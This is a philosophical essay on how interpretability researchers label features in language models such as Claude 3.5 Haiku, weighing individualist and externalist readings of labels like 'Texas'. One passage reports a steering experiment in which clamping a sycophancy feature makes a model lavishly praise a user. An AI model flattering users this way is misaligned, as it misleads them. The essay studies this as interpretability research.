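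This was a fair test of the label, because the researchers had chosen it from passages where the feature was active and then intervened where the feature was inactive. The new topic matched the label, but the label gave no reason to expect the model to claim to *be* the bridge. This suggests that we can't learn all of the feature's effects on the output from a description of its activating examples. Grindrod adds that this kind of steering is somewhat artificial, because it usually requires strengths that a feature would never normally reach and often makes the model produce nonsense.

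### What labels are about

Some labels describe a computational role rather than something in the world like a bridge. An *induction head*, for instance, is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever came after it. If a text mentions "Kofi Mensah" and later repeats "Kofi", the head makes "Mensah" more likely. The name would fit equally well if the text were random symbols. Templeton and colleagues found a feature with a similar kind of label, "addition", which was active on the names of code functions that add numbers. When they clamped it while the model processed code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3.

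Many other labels describe text. Grindrod randomly sampled 25 automatic labels for features in Gemma 2, a Google language model, and one was for the keyword "namespace" in code. We can check such a label by searching the input, without knowing anything about the world the input describes.

Labels for things in the world are also common. Grindrod's sample includes labels for salt, roofs, air conditioning systems and military campaigns. But the full labels claim less than the short names researchers use in conversation. The full label for salt is "references to salt in various contexts", and 12 of the 25 labels begin with "references to" or "terms related to". They describe text *about* salt or roofs. Shortening the salt label to "the salt feature" removes the mention of text.

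Mental or evaluative labels, such as "sycophantic praise", "openness and honesty" and "internal conflicts and dilemmas", are the most tempting to over-read. The activating examples that Templeton and colleagues print for the sycophancy feature are mostly lines in which people flatter someone else, including the Emperor Nero, yet Grindrod describes the feature as one that fires when the model is being sycophantic. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature at five times its maximum, the model lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". This intervention shows that the feature can affect the model's behaviour, but not that it is normally active when the model flatters someone. The researchers also warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different things.

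These groups overlap, and the wording of a label can put a feature in the wrong one. Templeton and colleagues found that their "unsafe code" feature was also active on images of people bypassing security measures, even though the label sounds like it describes a type of text.

### Four things "the Texas feature" can mean

Someone who calls a feature "the Texas feature" could be making any of four claims:

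- **Tag:** "Texas" is a convenient name for this feature, and any other name would have done.
- **Response:** the feature is active on inputs about Texas.
- **Role:** the feature does a particular job in the network's computation, such as connecting a city with its state capital.
- **Representation:** the feature represents Texas, in the sense that it stands for the state.

Researchers move easily between tags, response claims, and representation claims. Templeton and colleagues say that automatic labels provided a kind of helpful "variable name", which is close to a tag. In its summary of their work, Anthropic calls the Golden Gate Bridge feature "sensitive to mentions of" the bridge, which is a response claim. In the announcement of the public version, the same feature is "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge", which sounds much more like a representation claim.

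A feature name used only as a tag needs hardly any evidence, because it just has to pick out the same feature each time. A serial number would do this better. But if "Texas" is only a tag, it cannot help explain why the model answered "Austin".

### The evidence that each claim needs

To support the response claim, we would test the feature on text that separates the state of Texas from things that usually go with it. The feature should be active on a passage about the Alamo that never names the state, and on descriptions of Texas in other languages. It should be inactive, or nearly so, on a passage about Texas hold 'em poker or about Oklahoma. Templeton and colleagues tested another feature this way after finding it active on a misspelt variable in Python code. It was also active on similar mistakes in two other programming languages and on division by zero, which involves no misspelling,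 but it was not active on a misspelling in ordinary English. They concluded that it responds to a broad range of errors in code.

The Dallas prompt provides some evidence of this sort. The "Texas" features were active on it even though the word "Texas" does not appear there, so they do more than detect the word in the input. They might still respond to contexts in which "Texas" is a likely *next* word, and further tests would have to rule that out.

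Activating examples cannot establish what a label claims about a neuron's causal role, however many we collect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and its activating examples would be the same in both cases. We have to intervene on the neuron to tell which it does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) evaluates each label separately as a claim about which inputs activate a neuron and as a claim about its causal role.

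The swap that produced "Sacramento" is the relevant evidence for the Texas features' role. A good test of that role would also include questions where the features should *not* matter. Templeton and colleagues did this with a "California" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and set each active feature to zero in turn. Zeroing the California feature had one of the five largest effects on the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". It had little effect when they asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, as we would expect if the feature helps find a state's capital.

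The same experiment shows that how strongly a feature activates can be a poor guide to how much it affects the output. The California feature was only the 97th most active on the prompt about the capital, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The team admits that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, and that for some other prompts the method did not reveal any interesting intermediate steps.

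The representation claim is harder to support. Chalmers holds that a pattern of internal activity is a representation only if it stands for something in the world. Naming a feature after something in the world doesn't show that the feature represents it. Sunburn is named after the sun, and only the sun can cause it, but burnt skin doesn't represent the sun. Similarly, "Texas" might be the best available word for what activates a feature, even if the feature represents nothing.

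One difference is that representations can be *wrong*. Suppose the Texas feature is also active on a passage about Oklahoma. If we only meant that the feature responds to inputs about Texas, our label was inaccurate, and we should widen it to something like "Texas and nearby states". If we meant that it represents Texas, we could also keep the label and say that the network has mistaken Oklahoma for Texas. The feature's activity is the same in both cases, so we need a standard for what the feature is *supposed* to respond to before we can choose between them.

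This problem already comes up with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which activates weakly on other landmarks. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations. A weak activation might express low confidence that the bridge is present, or it might mark a related idea. It might also come from interference between overlapping features or a flaw in the autoencoder, or the label might slightly misdescribe the feature. If the cause is low confidence or interference, we can keep the label and treat the landmarks as doubtful cases or errors. If the label is inaccurate, the landmarks are part of what the feature responds to. The ratings by Claude 3 Opus cannot distinguish between these cases, because they measure how well the label fits the feature and would fall in both.

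On one reasonable view, an internal state represents Texas if it responds to inputs about Texas and the network uses it to answer questions about Texas. If this view is right, the evidence above goes a long way towards showing that these features represent *something*. But that conclusion depends on a theory of representation, which the label "Texas" does not supply. The theory would also have to explain why the features represent Texas itself rather than, say, a pattern in how people write about Texas, since both would lead to the same answers on nearly all the text a network processes.

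Even if a feature represents Texas, we could learn little from it about what the network takes to be true of Texas. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It could also have either of these as a goal, or merely be supposing it. This is another reason for caution about mental labels, since an active feature for internal conflict might represent conflict in a story, in the user or in the model. We would learn about the model's own state only in the last case.

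For each of the features they examined most closely, Templeton and colleagues tried to show that the relevant concept is reliably present when the feature is active (a response claim) and that intervening on the feature has a relevant effect on behaviour (a role claim). They present the results as evidence of what the features represent, but someone could accept every result and still deny that the features represent anything. So premise 2 fairly describes how most features get their names, but it does not support premise 3, that labels of this kind ascribe broad content. A defender of premise 3 has to argue both that these labels ascribe content and that the content is broad.

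## The individualist readings: labels as glosses or as narrow content

An individualist can explain "Austin" by the network's internal states alone if they treat the label "Texas" as a gloss or as ascribing a narrow content. Treating it as a gloss means rejecting premise 4 of the combination claim, and treating it as ascribing a narrow content means rejecting premise 3. The individualist can defend either reading with Fodor's argument that a science of behaviour should treat internal duplicates alike.

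### Fodor's argument from causal powers

Wilson (1992), in *Individualism, Causal Powers, and Explanation*, breaks the argument into steps. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. Sciences classify things by their causal powers, that is, by what the things can bring about.
2. A scientific psychology must therefore classify mental states by their causal powers.
3. A thing's causal powers depend only on its intrinsic physical properties.
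4. Internal duplicates have the same intrinsic physical properties, so a scientific psychology must classify their mental states together.

Fodor illustrated the idea by calling every particle in the universe an "H-particle" while his dime is heads up and a "T-particle" while it is tails up. Turning the dime over would change every particle from one kind to the other, but it wouldn't change what any particle could do, so a physics that used the distinction would be absurd. Fodor thought a psychology that classified Oscar's thoughts differently from his twin's would be mistaken in the same way.

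Patching comes close to putting this argument into practice. For Fodor, two things have the same causal powers if they would have the same effects in every context that the laws of nature allow. An experimenter can move an activation from one context to another and compare its effects, which nobody can do with a belief. The patched output depends only on the copied numbers and the rest of the network. If two activations consist of the same numbers, patching in either one therefore gives the same output, wherever the networks that produced them were running. So if "Texas" ascribes a content that could differ between two such activations, the difference looks uncomfortably like the one between H-particles and T-particles.

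### Sciences that classify by relations

Wilson objects that "causal powers" has to mean different things in steps 1 and 3. In a restricted sense, a thing's causal powers are what it can do because of its intrinsic properties. Step 3 is then true but step 1 is false, because many sciences classify things by their history or relations. Epidemiologists group viral diseases together because viruses cause them, although the diseases have very different effects. Biologists could assign two biochemically identical organisms to different species if they had separate ancestries. A physical duplicate of the Earth that did not orbit a star would not be a planet. If we extended "causal powers" to cover relations like these, step 1 would be true but step 3 would be false.

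One way to rescue the argument is to treat relational classes as provisional. Wilson considers the victims of the Hiroshima bombing, many of whom developed cancer. We might first pick these people out by where they were in 1945, but each person's cancer is explained by damage to their cells. Once we know about the damage, we can classify people by it instead. Similarly, physicists separated weight into mass, which is intrinsic, and a gravitational relation. But Wilson argues that many relational classes can't be replaced like this. For example, we can't remove the star from the concept of a planet without losing the concept.

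Within a single network, the Texas feature resembles the cancer case. Researchers find it through the text that activates it, but they can then specify it as a direction, which is all they need to intervene. Comparisons between networks look more like the species case. Two separately trained networks have no common coordinates, so the numbers that specify a Texas direction in one do not help researchers find a Texas direction in the other. The two features are alike in what they respond to and what they help the network do. The relational description therefore seems dispensable when we explain one network's answer, but harder to avoid when we generalise about many networks.

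Once Fodor had accepted relational classes such as planets, he needed another reason to exclude broad content. In *A Modal Argument for Narrow Content*, he proposed that a difference between two causes is a difference in causal powers only if its link to the difference in their effects is not a matter of definition. People with siblings have the "power" to have sons who are nephews, but only because of what those words mean. Fodor thought broad content also fails this test because it is true by definition that thoughts about water lead to water-directed behaviour and thoughts about XYZ to XYZ-directed behaviour.

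Baker's *Content and Context* (1994) offers a counterexample. In English, "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and the less valuable nephrite. In another community, a word that sounds the same covers only jadeite. Two duplicates, one from each community, appear on identical quiz shows. Each sees a piece of nephrite and answers, "The stone is jade." The English speaker wins and the other contestant loses because their beliefs have different truth conditions, yet no definition connects those truth conditions with winning a prize.

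Someone might reply that the judges made the difference, since the losing contestant could have won by making the same sounds in the other studio. Baker argues that any comparison strict enough to exclude her case would also exclude being a planet, since a duplicate of the Earth would follow the Earth's path if we put it in the Earth's orbit. Her argument shows only that Fodor has no general principle that forbids psychologists from classifying beliefs by broad content, not that they should do so.

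Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, also rejects Fodor's argument, but her diagnosis is more useful to an individualist. She thinks the problem with classifying things as H-particles is that it explains nothing and only redescribes what ordinary physics already explains, not that the classification is relational. The same might be true of worldly labels on features, but to find out we would have to look at particular explanations.

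### Egan on theory and gloss

Egan's main example is David Marr's theory of early vision, which describes how the visual system works out three-dimensional shape from two-dimensional images. Burge had used the same theory as evidence for anti-individualism. According to Marr, one early process smooths the image slightly and then computes how fast the slope of the brightness changes at each point. The result crosses zero wherever the brightness changes suddenly, which often happens at the edge of an object.

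We could call this process an edge detector. If we moved the same visual system to a world where sudden changes in brightness usually came from shadows, it would compute the same function in the same way, and only our description of the process in terms of edges would have to change. Egan concludes that the theory consists of the function and the mechanism that computes it. The description in terms of edges helps people understand the theory, but it is a gloss and not part of the theory.

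Egan gives three reasons why Marr might have used worldly descriptions anyway. First, a formal theory is easier to follow in familiar terms. Second, worldly descriptions help explain why the visual system succeeds in its surroundings. For example, the system treats a set of moving points as parts of a rigid body whenever their motion is consistent with one. Shimon Ullman proved that if the body is rigid, three views of four suitably placed points are enough to recover their arrangement in space. The method works because most things around us are rigid, and the same mechanism would often fail if most things changed shape as they moved. Third, the theory has to connect with the world because it answers a question about the world, namely how people see the shapes of things.

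*Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk 2025) reconstructs this view as Egan developed it in later papers. Egan now sets two conditions for content to belong to a theory. Scientists must use content to decide which states count as the same, and some natural relation, not the scientists' convenience, must determine what the content is. She thinks labels in neuroscience usually fail both. A brain area that responds to faces also responds to face-like shapes and to two dots above a curved line, and on her view researchers choose the label "face" because readers care about faces.

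### The Texas explanation without its names

To apply Egan's view to Claude 3.5 Haiku, we can replace the names of the feature groups with letters. Let A, B, C and D be the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". On the Dallas prompt, A raises B, then B and C raise D, and D raises the score of one output token. If we push B below zero and switch on another group, E, a different token becomes the most likely output.

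The gloss reading accounts very well for the intervention results. It includes every cause and effect that the interventions tested, as well as the main finding that the model takes an intermediate step between its input and its output.

Without the labels, we first lose an easy way to extend the explanation to new prompts. Someone who knows that B is the "Texas" group will expect it to be active on a prompt about Houston or El Paso, and will expect "Austin" to follow. With only the letters, they would have to run the network on those prompts to find out. Chalmers makes a similar point about explanations that mention only a system's algorithm. Such an explanation may predict every action, but it can be too complicated for people to follow, it doesn't give the system's reasons, and it may miss generalisations. He still thinks both kinds of explanation are useful, and that the algorithmic one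 often predicts better.

The account in letters also leaves out the fact that "Austin" was the right answer, but this is not much of a problem for Egan. We can explain why it was right by adding to the account the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, just as we add to Marr's theory the fact that most things are rigid. This explanation needs a fact about Texas, but it doesn't obviously need the claim that B *represents* Texas.

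Egan's later view also partly recovers the generalisation. Heemskerk reports that Egan allows a theory to include an "ecological component", meaning facts about what a system's internal states reliably correlate with in its normal environment. The theory could therefore include the fact that B is active on text about Texas. It would keep the previous section's response claim and role claim, and treat only the representation claim as a gloss.

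This version is more plausible than one that bans the word "Texas", and it can still be individualist, because an individualist can mention the surroundings as long as they don't determine which internal states count as the same. The difficulty is that the team used the features' apparent meanings as well as their roles to put the Texas group together. A fair test of the gloss reading would be to cluster the features by their connections, without looking at any labels. If this produced the same groups, the meanings were a convenient shortcut. If it produced different groups that predicted the effects of interventions less well, the team's classification depended partly on the meanings.

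### An objection from face cells

Heemskerk accepts both of Egan's conditions but argues that content sometimes meets them. His example is Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of macaque brain cells that respond to faces. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape (such as the position of the hairline) and 25 for its appearance (such as the texture of the skin). They found that some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance.

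Both types of cell compute a *dot product*: they multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. To simplify, suppose two numbers describe a face, 3 for shape and 1 for appearance. A cell with the weights (1, 0) gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, and a cell with the weights (0, 1) gives 1. Heemskerk argues that the function can't distinguish the cells, because both compute the same kind of function. Chang and Tsao distinguish them by what they encode, so content is part of the theory here.

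The example carries over to interpretability, because a sparse autoencoder's encoder also computes the strength of each feature with a dot product. The obvious reply also carries over, which is that we could tell the cells apart by their weights, since the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) are different. Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle determines the weights, that researchers can only find them by measuring how a cell responds to different faces, and that the numbers alone would not explain what the cell contributes to recognising a face.

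The first half of that answer is weaker for an artificial network, whose weights anyone can read from a file without knowing what the network's inputs are about. The second half still applies, since a list of weights does not explain how a network names state capitals. Whether that matters depends on what we want to explain. Egan thinks a theory of the mechanism behind an ability will probably be individualist, but a theory of how someone behaves in particular surroundings, as in social psychology, probably won't be.

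Heemskerk's objection also gives the combination claim only limited support. He requires any change in content to make a difference to the system. He imagines a world in which faces have lost their distinctive shapes but give off distinctive sounds, which the shape cells now encode. Either the animal can no longer recognise faces, or its cells now have to process them differently. Similarly, a state cannot represent a property that the rest of the system has no means of detecting or using. These limits seem to exclude the difference between water and XYZ, which changes nothing inside Oscar. If so, Heemskerk gives a reason to accept premise 4 for a kind of content that internal duplicates would share, which an individualist might well welcome.

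Heemskerk suggests three signs that content belongs to a theory: a hypothesis about what the system itself can decode, a technical definition of the content, and an ability that connects with the outside world. The Texas features do well on the first, because the interventions show that later layers use them. They arguably do well on the third, because naming a capital is a task about the world. But they lack a precise technical definition, because "Texas" is an ordinary word that the team attached to a hand-picked group of features. Heemskerk concedes that "face" is only a gloss in Chang and Tsao's study for the same reason, so by his test "Texas" is probably a gloss too.

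### Why someone might want narrow content

The other individualist reading keeps content in the explanation but makes it narrow. Egan reports an argument of this sort by Brian Loar. Suppose we find a diary with the entry, "No swimming today; the water is too rough." We can explain why the diarist didn't swim without knowing whether she lived on Earth or Twin Earth, and finding out which liquid was in her lake would add nothing to the explanation. How she thought of the liquid seems to explain her decision, and a duplicate of her would think of it in the same way.

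Loar also describes a case in which worldly labels are too coarse. Paul, an English speaker, believes that he has arthritis in his ankles. On a visit to Paris, he hears of a disease called "arthrite" and comes to believe that he has that too, without realising that it is the same disease. If we report only that Paul believes he has arthritis in his ankles, we miss that he has two beliefs. Only one of them might lead him to take the aspirin he knows is good for "arthritis".

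Language models can be like Paul. Chalmers discusses work in which researchers edited the model GPT-J so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model would also advise people to go to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and it seemed to handle "cheese" and "fromage" separately. If we had labelled the edited state "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome", we would have expected the model to do more than it did. We might have predicted the gaps if the label had described how the model treats the tower as well as which tower it is.

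### Chalmers's three responses to externalism

Chalmers wants interpretability to recover what a system believes and aims at. Externalists tend to hold that a system represents water only if it has a suitable causal connection to water. If they are right, full knowledge of the network is not enough to recover the system's beliefs and aims. Chalmers offers three responses.

The most direct response is to include the system's surroundings among the facts we use to interpret it, but Chalmers admits that it isn't obvious how to specify the surroundings in advance, and that we may not know the relevant facts. Alternatively, we could restrict interpretability to narrow content. Chalmers has argued elsewhere that every mental state has narrow as well as broad content, and he thinks narrow content may be enough for many purposes. He also suggests a compromise in which we use facts about the surroundings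 when we have them and relatively narrow descriptions when we don't. For example, he replaces "water" with "the clear liquid around here", and he thinks we can usually make such replacements without losing much explanatory power.

Only the restriction to narrow content would fully satisfy an individualist. Whether it could work for the Texas feature depends on what the feature's narrow content would be.

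### Tokens, roles and descriptions

The most precise candidate is a pattern over tokens, a complete record of how strongly the feature responds to each possible input. The network's weights determine this pattern, so any duplicate of the network would share it. This proposal is also close to one of the two principles Chalmers finds in most theories of content, that what a state represents depends on what it carries information about.

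Nobody could read such a record, because a network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token sequences. To summarise the sequences that activate the feature, we would need a phrase like "text about Texas", which again refers to something in the world. Even "the word 'Texas'" isn't strictly narrow. The network receives ID numbers, and a separate program called a tokenizer converts text into them. With a different tokenizer, the number that used to stand for "Texas" might stand for "Ohio". The label would be narrow only if we counted the tokenizer as part of the network.

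Gabriel Segal proposed narrow contents for the states in Marr's theory. Egan objects that these contents would be "wildly disjunctive", with a separate entry for every possible normal cause. She also doubts that they could explain anything about later processing that the uninterpreted states couldn't. Her second objection seems right about a feature's pattern of activation over tokens. A complete record of the feature's responses describes what the vehicle does, and calling that record "content" adds nothing to the description.

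A feature's role among other features is a more promising candidate. Chalmers's other principle is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. One difference between the Texas and California features is that the Texas features raise "say Austin" and not "say Sacramento". A duplicate would share this role too, as long as we consider only relations inside the network.

Grindrod defends a related view called *holism*, on which relations among words help to determine what the words mean. His thesis concerns the picture of word meaning that language models suggest, not what features represent, and he doesn't offer it as an account of narrow content. But he argues that features belong in the same network of relations as words. He finds that features don't look like basic parts that combine into word meanings, as "male" and "unmarried" might combine into "bachelor". For example,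 one of the four main features active on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* responds to forms of the word "grow", which leaves little of the meaning for the other three to supply. He concludes that features are meaningful units on a par with words, and that models place both words and features near others with similar meanings.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holists can't explain when words in two different systems mean the same thing. Grindrod answers that two models capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that its nearest neighbours are the same words in both, even if the models have different numbers of dimensions. This would help an individualist compare the Texas features of different networks without mentioning Texas.

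But a feature's neighbours depend on the dictionary as well as the model. Larger dictionaries split one "San Francisco" feature into several, so a feature could have different neighbours in different dictionaries for the same model. Grindrod also notes that there is always another direction between any two directions, so the network of features might have infinitely many members. He replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. That is plausible as a claim about meanings, but it relies on our understanding of salt and air conditioning, not on anything we have found in the activations.

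Nearness may also be too coarse for this purpose. The Texas and California features could be close neighbours, since both concern large US states, but lead to different answers. We would therefore need to specify what each feature causes. We could say that the Texas features connect "Dallas" with "say Austin", but those are also world-level labels. Describing their roles instead would require more labels, and so on. We could eventually replace every label with a letter and describe the whole pattern of connections at once. That description would be narrow, but it would be a much longer version of the account in letters.

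An associated description avoids this problem because people can read it. For "Texas", we might try "the large southern state around here whose cities include Dallas and Houston". As with "the clear liquid around here", this description could pick out a different place for a duplicate in other surroundings.

The description still contains "state", "southern", "Dallas" and "Houston". If Burge is right that his argument works for nearly any sort of word, then most of these ascribe broad content as well. The label now depends less on the surroundings, but it still depends on them. This is enough for Chalmers's compromise, which asks only for *relatively* narrow contents, but it does not give an individualist grounds to reject premise 3.

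It is also unclear what "around here" means for a language model. Oscar lives near water, but nothing similar connects a network in a data centre with Texas. We could try the description "the state that my training text calls 'Texas'", but this refers to the network's history. Chalmers finds it tricky to say whether a language model's states are mainly about words or also about the world. He thinks models can at least represent the world's structure and arguably inherit the meanings of the language they use. If a model inherits the meaning of "Texas" from the people who wrote its training text, that meaning depends on a community outside the model, much as the meaning of "arthritis" does for Burge's patient.

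### Pointing to a content we can't state

Features may still have narrow content despite these difficulties. As Egan reports it, Loar replies that we can identify a narrow content without stating it directly. When we hear about Paul's trip to Paris, we understand how he thinks about his ankles, even though no single phrase captures it. Similarly, we could use "Texas" to point to whatever content the feature has, just as someone who couldn't describe a shape geometrically can pick it out as "the shape of this penny".

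This is a reasonable defence of narrow content in people, because we already have an idea of how things seem to Paul and can use it to predict what he will do. We have no similar independent grasp of how things are for a group of features. We have only their responses and effects, and the gloss reading already includes both. Defenders of narrow content would need a case in which it explains an output that the responses and effects don't. The edited Eiffel Tower state isn't such a case, because a list of the prompts on which the edit works would account for the gaps just as well. The gloss reading is therefore stronger for now, although its defenders still have to show that they can pick out the right groups of features without relying on what the features seem to mean.

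## The anti-individualist reading: labels as broad content

An anti-individualist reads the label "Texas" literally, as ascribing a content that depends on the network's surroundings or history, and holds that the explanation of "Austin" would be worse without it. The anti-individualist therefore accepts premises 3 and 4 of the combination claim but rejects premise 1 in its strong sense, that the tests classify states by their internal properties alone.

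### Burge on Marr's theory of vision

In "Individualism and Psychology" (1986), Burge argued that a respected science already works this way. His example was Marr's theory of vision. Slightly shortened, the argument as Egan reconstructs it is:

1. Marr's theory classifies some states of the visual system by what they represent.
2. What such a state represents depends on the physical things that normally cause it.
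3. Different things could normally cause the same state without any change in the person's eyes or nervous system.
4. The state would then represent something different, so the theory would classify it differently.
5. The theory therefore classifies states partly by the person's surroundings.

Burge supported step 2 with examples of how Marr explains vision. He thought these explanations assume that people have adapted to their surroundings well enough to get accurate information from them under normal conditions.

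Egan disputes step 1 because she thinks the worldly descriptions are only a gloss. Part of her evidence is that the earliest states in Marr's theory stand for blobs, line endings and similar patterns in the image on the retina, not for things in the scene.

Egan's point about images also applies to text. A feature for the keyword "namespace" responds to a pattern in the input, much as Marr's earliest states do. But a later stage of Marr's theory describes the depth and orientation of visible surfaces, which are part of the scene. The "Texas" features look more like that later stage, because they were active on a prompt that never names Texas. An anti-individualist can concede that many labels are only about text and still defend the "Texas" label.

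Step 2 is harder to apply to language models. An object's edge affects the visual system through the light that reaches the eye, but Texas affects a model only because people wrote about Texas and other people collected what they wrote. The anti-individualist needs to explain how such a distant cause could determine what a feature represents.

### Cappelen and Dever's criticism of interpretability

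The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue in *Making AI Intelligible* that much interpretability research looks for content in the wrong place. They imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes "550" a measure of her creditworthiness. She also asks what the number 13,483 means in the output of one neuron in the middle of the network.

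With an ordinary program, we could answer such questions by reading the code. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a short program that tries to divide 5009 by every number from 2 to 5008. When it prints "5009 is a prime number", the output means that 5009 is prime because of what the program computed. A neural network's computations are too complicated to read like this, so researchers have built tools to extract contents from them. Cappelen and Dever mention feature visualisation, which typically generates an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible.

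Cappelen and Dever think this approach is wrong about what kind of fact content is. We could examine a dollar bill's atoms, molecules and threads and never find out what makes it valuable, because its value depends on how people use it. They argue that content similarly depends on a system's relations to its environment and society. They point out that we already attribute contents to people, whose brains are also neural networks, without tracing the connections between their neurons.

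Theories of human content need changes to fit AI systems. According to one theory, a visual experience represents a snake because recognising snakes helped our ancestors survive, but SmartCredit has no ancestors. Cappelen and Dever propose keeping the general pattern of these theories and dropping the details specific to humans. When there are several ways to do this, they would choose the one that gives interpreters the most knowledge.

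A network's training is an obvious replacement for ancestry. In an imagined dialogue in the book, a programmer changes the messages of a program that assesses moles, so that it announces a murder verdict instead of a chance of malignancy. The program doesn't become legal software, because its training shaped it to assess moles.

The comparison with the dollar bill supports the claim that a network's internal states alone don't determine their content. But Cappelen and Dever's further conclusion, that studying a network's computations is the wrong way to make its decisions explainable, doesn't follow from their observation that people explained their decisions long before anyone knew about neurons. Lucie wants to know whether her income or her late payments lowered her score, and she can't learn which of them the network used from a theory of what "income" means. Similarly, we couldn't have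 learned from facts about Texas and the English language whether Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin in two steps.

Most of the research on labelling features came after the book, and it partly escapes the criticism. Feature visualisation can work with the network alone, but labelling by activating examples also requires text that people wrote and a labeller who can read it. When the labeller recognises that a passage is about Texas, she relies on what English speakers mean by "Texas", the sort of social fact that Cappelen and Dever consider essential, but she uses it only to understand the passage. She doesn't need to know how training shaped the feature or what people use the model for, and she would give the same label to the same feature in an identical network that came about by accident. The method therefore uses facts about the outside world without explaining how they could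 give the feature its content.

### Reference inherited from human writers

One possible explanation comes from the philosophy of names. On Saul Kripke's theory, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because today's uses of the name go back, from speaker to speaker, to people who knew him. Someone can therefore refer to Aristotle even if most of what they believe about him is false. In "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen draw on this tradition to argue that a language model's words can refer to things the model has never encountered, because the words in its training text have a history of use that connects them with the world.

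A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller suggests the opposite. In the version retold in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islanders and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to reply in place of either one. The octopus does not know what the signals for "coconut" refer to, so its messages seem to mean nothing.

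We can refer to Aristotle without having met him, so a model's lack of contact with coconuts can't be the whole problem. A better objection is that, on Kripke's account, speakers *intend* to use a name as others do, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. An anti-individualist who follows Cappelen and Dever could treat this intention as specific to human reference and look for a substitute in training, which makes a model's use of words conform to that of human writers.

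If reference is inherited in this way, *pretraining* is enough to provide it. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. GPT-2 XL had no further training, but its word "Texas" would refer to Texas just as much as the same word from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic trained further to act as an assistant. Training on human feedback would make a model's statements about Texas more reliable without changing what they were about.

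This theory is about words, but features aren't words. Nobody passed the "Texas" features on to the model. They might share the reference of the word "Texas" if their function were to process that word, but they were active on a prompt that didn't contain it. We would need a further account of what connects a feature to a word, or to the thing the word refers to.

### The vector grounding problem

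Coelho Mollo and Millière ask directly about internal states. Their *vector grounding problem* is how the lists of numbers that a network computes could be about anything in the world, apart from how people interpret them. They distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding":

- Referential grounding connects a representation with the thing it represents.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with representations of sights, sounds or movements.
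- Relational grounding connects it with other words.
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to reach a shared understanding.
- Epistemic grounding connects it with a store of knowledge.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect representations to other representations and leave open what any of them is about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

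Coelho Mollo and Millière question whether training on images would help a network refer to things in the world. They imagine a brain implant that records everything people see, hear and do over their whole lives. A network trained to predict these recordings would connect the word "dog" with barking and with the sight of dogs. But it would only have records of *other* people's contact with dogs, much as a language model only has their writing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's activity on pictures of the bridge is therefore evidence that the feature connects text with images, but it doesn't settle whether the feature refers to the bridge.

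Another suggestion is that a network represents a part of the world if its internal states have a matching structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe evidence that they sometimes do. Researchers have predicted the coordinates of cities from language models' internal states with better than chance accuracy. In another study, GPT-3 was given some colour words paired with numerical colour codes and then produced fairly good codes for other colour words. But structure alone doesn't determine which part of the world the states are about, because more than one thing can have the same structure. A map that shows only dots and distances would fit any set of towns with the same layout.

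Coelho Mollo and Millière think most theories of content share two further requirements. A state must carry information about a thing through some causal connection, and the state's history must have given it the *function* of carrying that information. For example, some neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution favoured them for doing so. If such a neuron fires when there is no edge, it fails to perform its function and so misrepresents the scene. Smoke also carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent anything because it doesn't have the function of carrying that information.

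### Shea's theory and the two kinds of training

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives a version of this view that suits artificial networks, because it allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution. Roughly, a system has the function of producing an outcome if it does so reliably, and partly because it has done so in the past. An internal state then represents the condition whose relation to the state explains how the system performs that function. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, emphasise that what a state represents therefore depends on how later parts of the system use it, as well as what causes it.

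To apply Shea's theory to the "Texas" features, we need to know which outcome training rewarded. Pretraining rewards predicting text. Suppose nearly all the training text wrongly places a small Oklahoma town in Texas. A pretrained model will predict this text better if the town's name activates its "Texas" features. If the features' function is to help predict text, this activation is a success. It would be a mistake only if their function were to track the state itself, but pretraining did nothing to correct the activation.

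Training on human feedback can change this. Raters compare a model's answers, and training makes the ones they prefer more likely. If the raters look at a map, they will reject the claim that the town is in Texas, and training will tend to weaken the connection between the town and the "Texas" features. The town's location then affects the network by a route that doesn't depend on the mistaken text. This is a good reason to say that the features have the function of tracking Texas. Coelho Mollo and Millière make their strongest claims about models trained this way. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they also allow that some models can achieve referential grounding in limited domains without such training.

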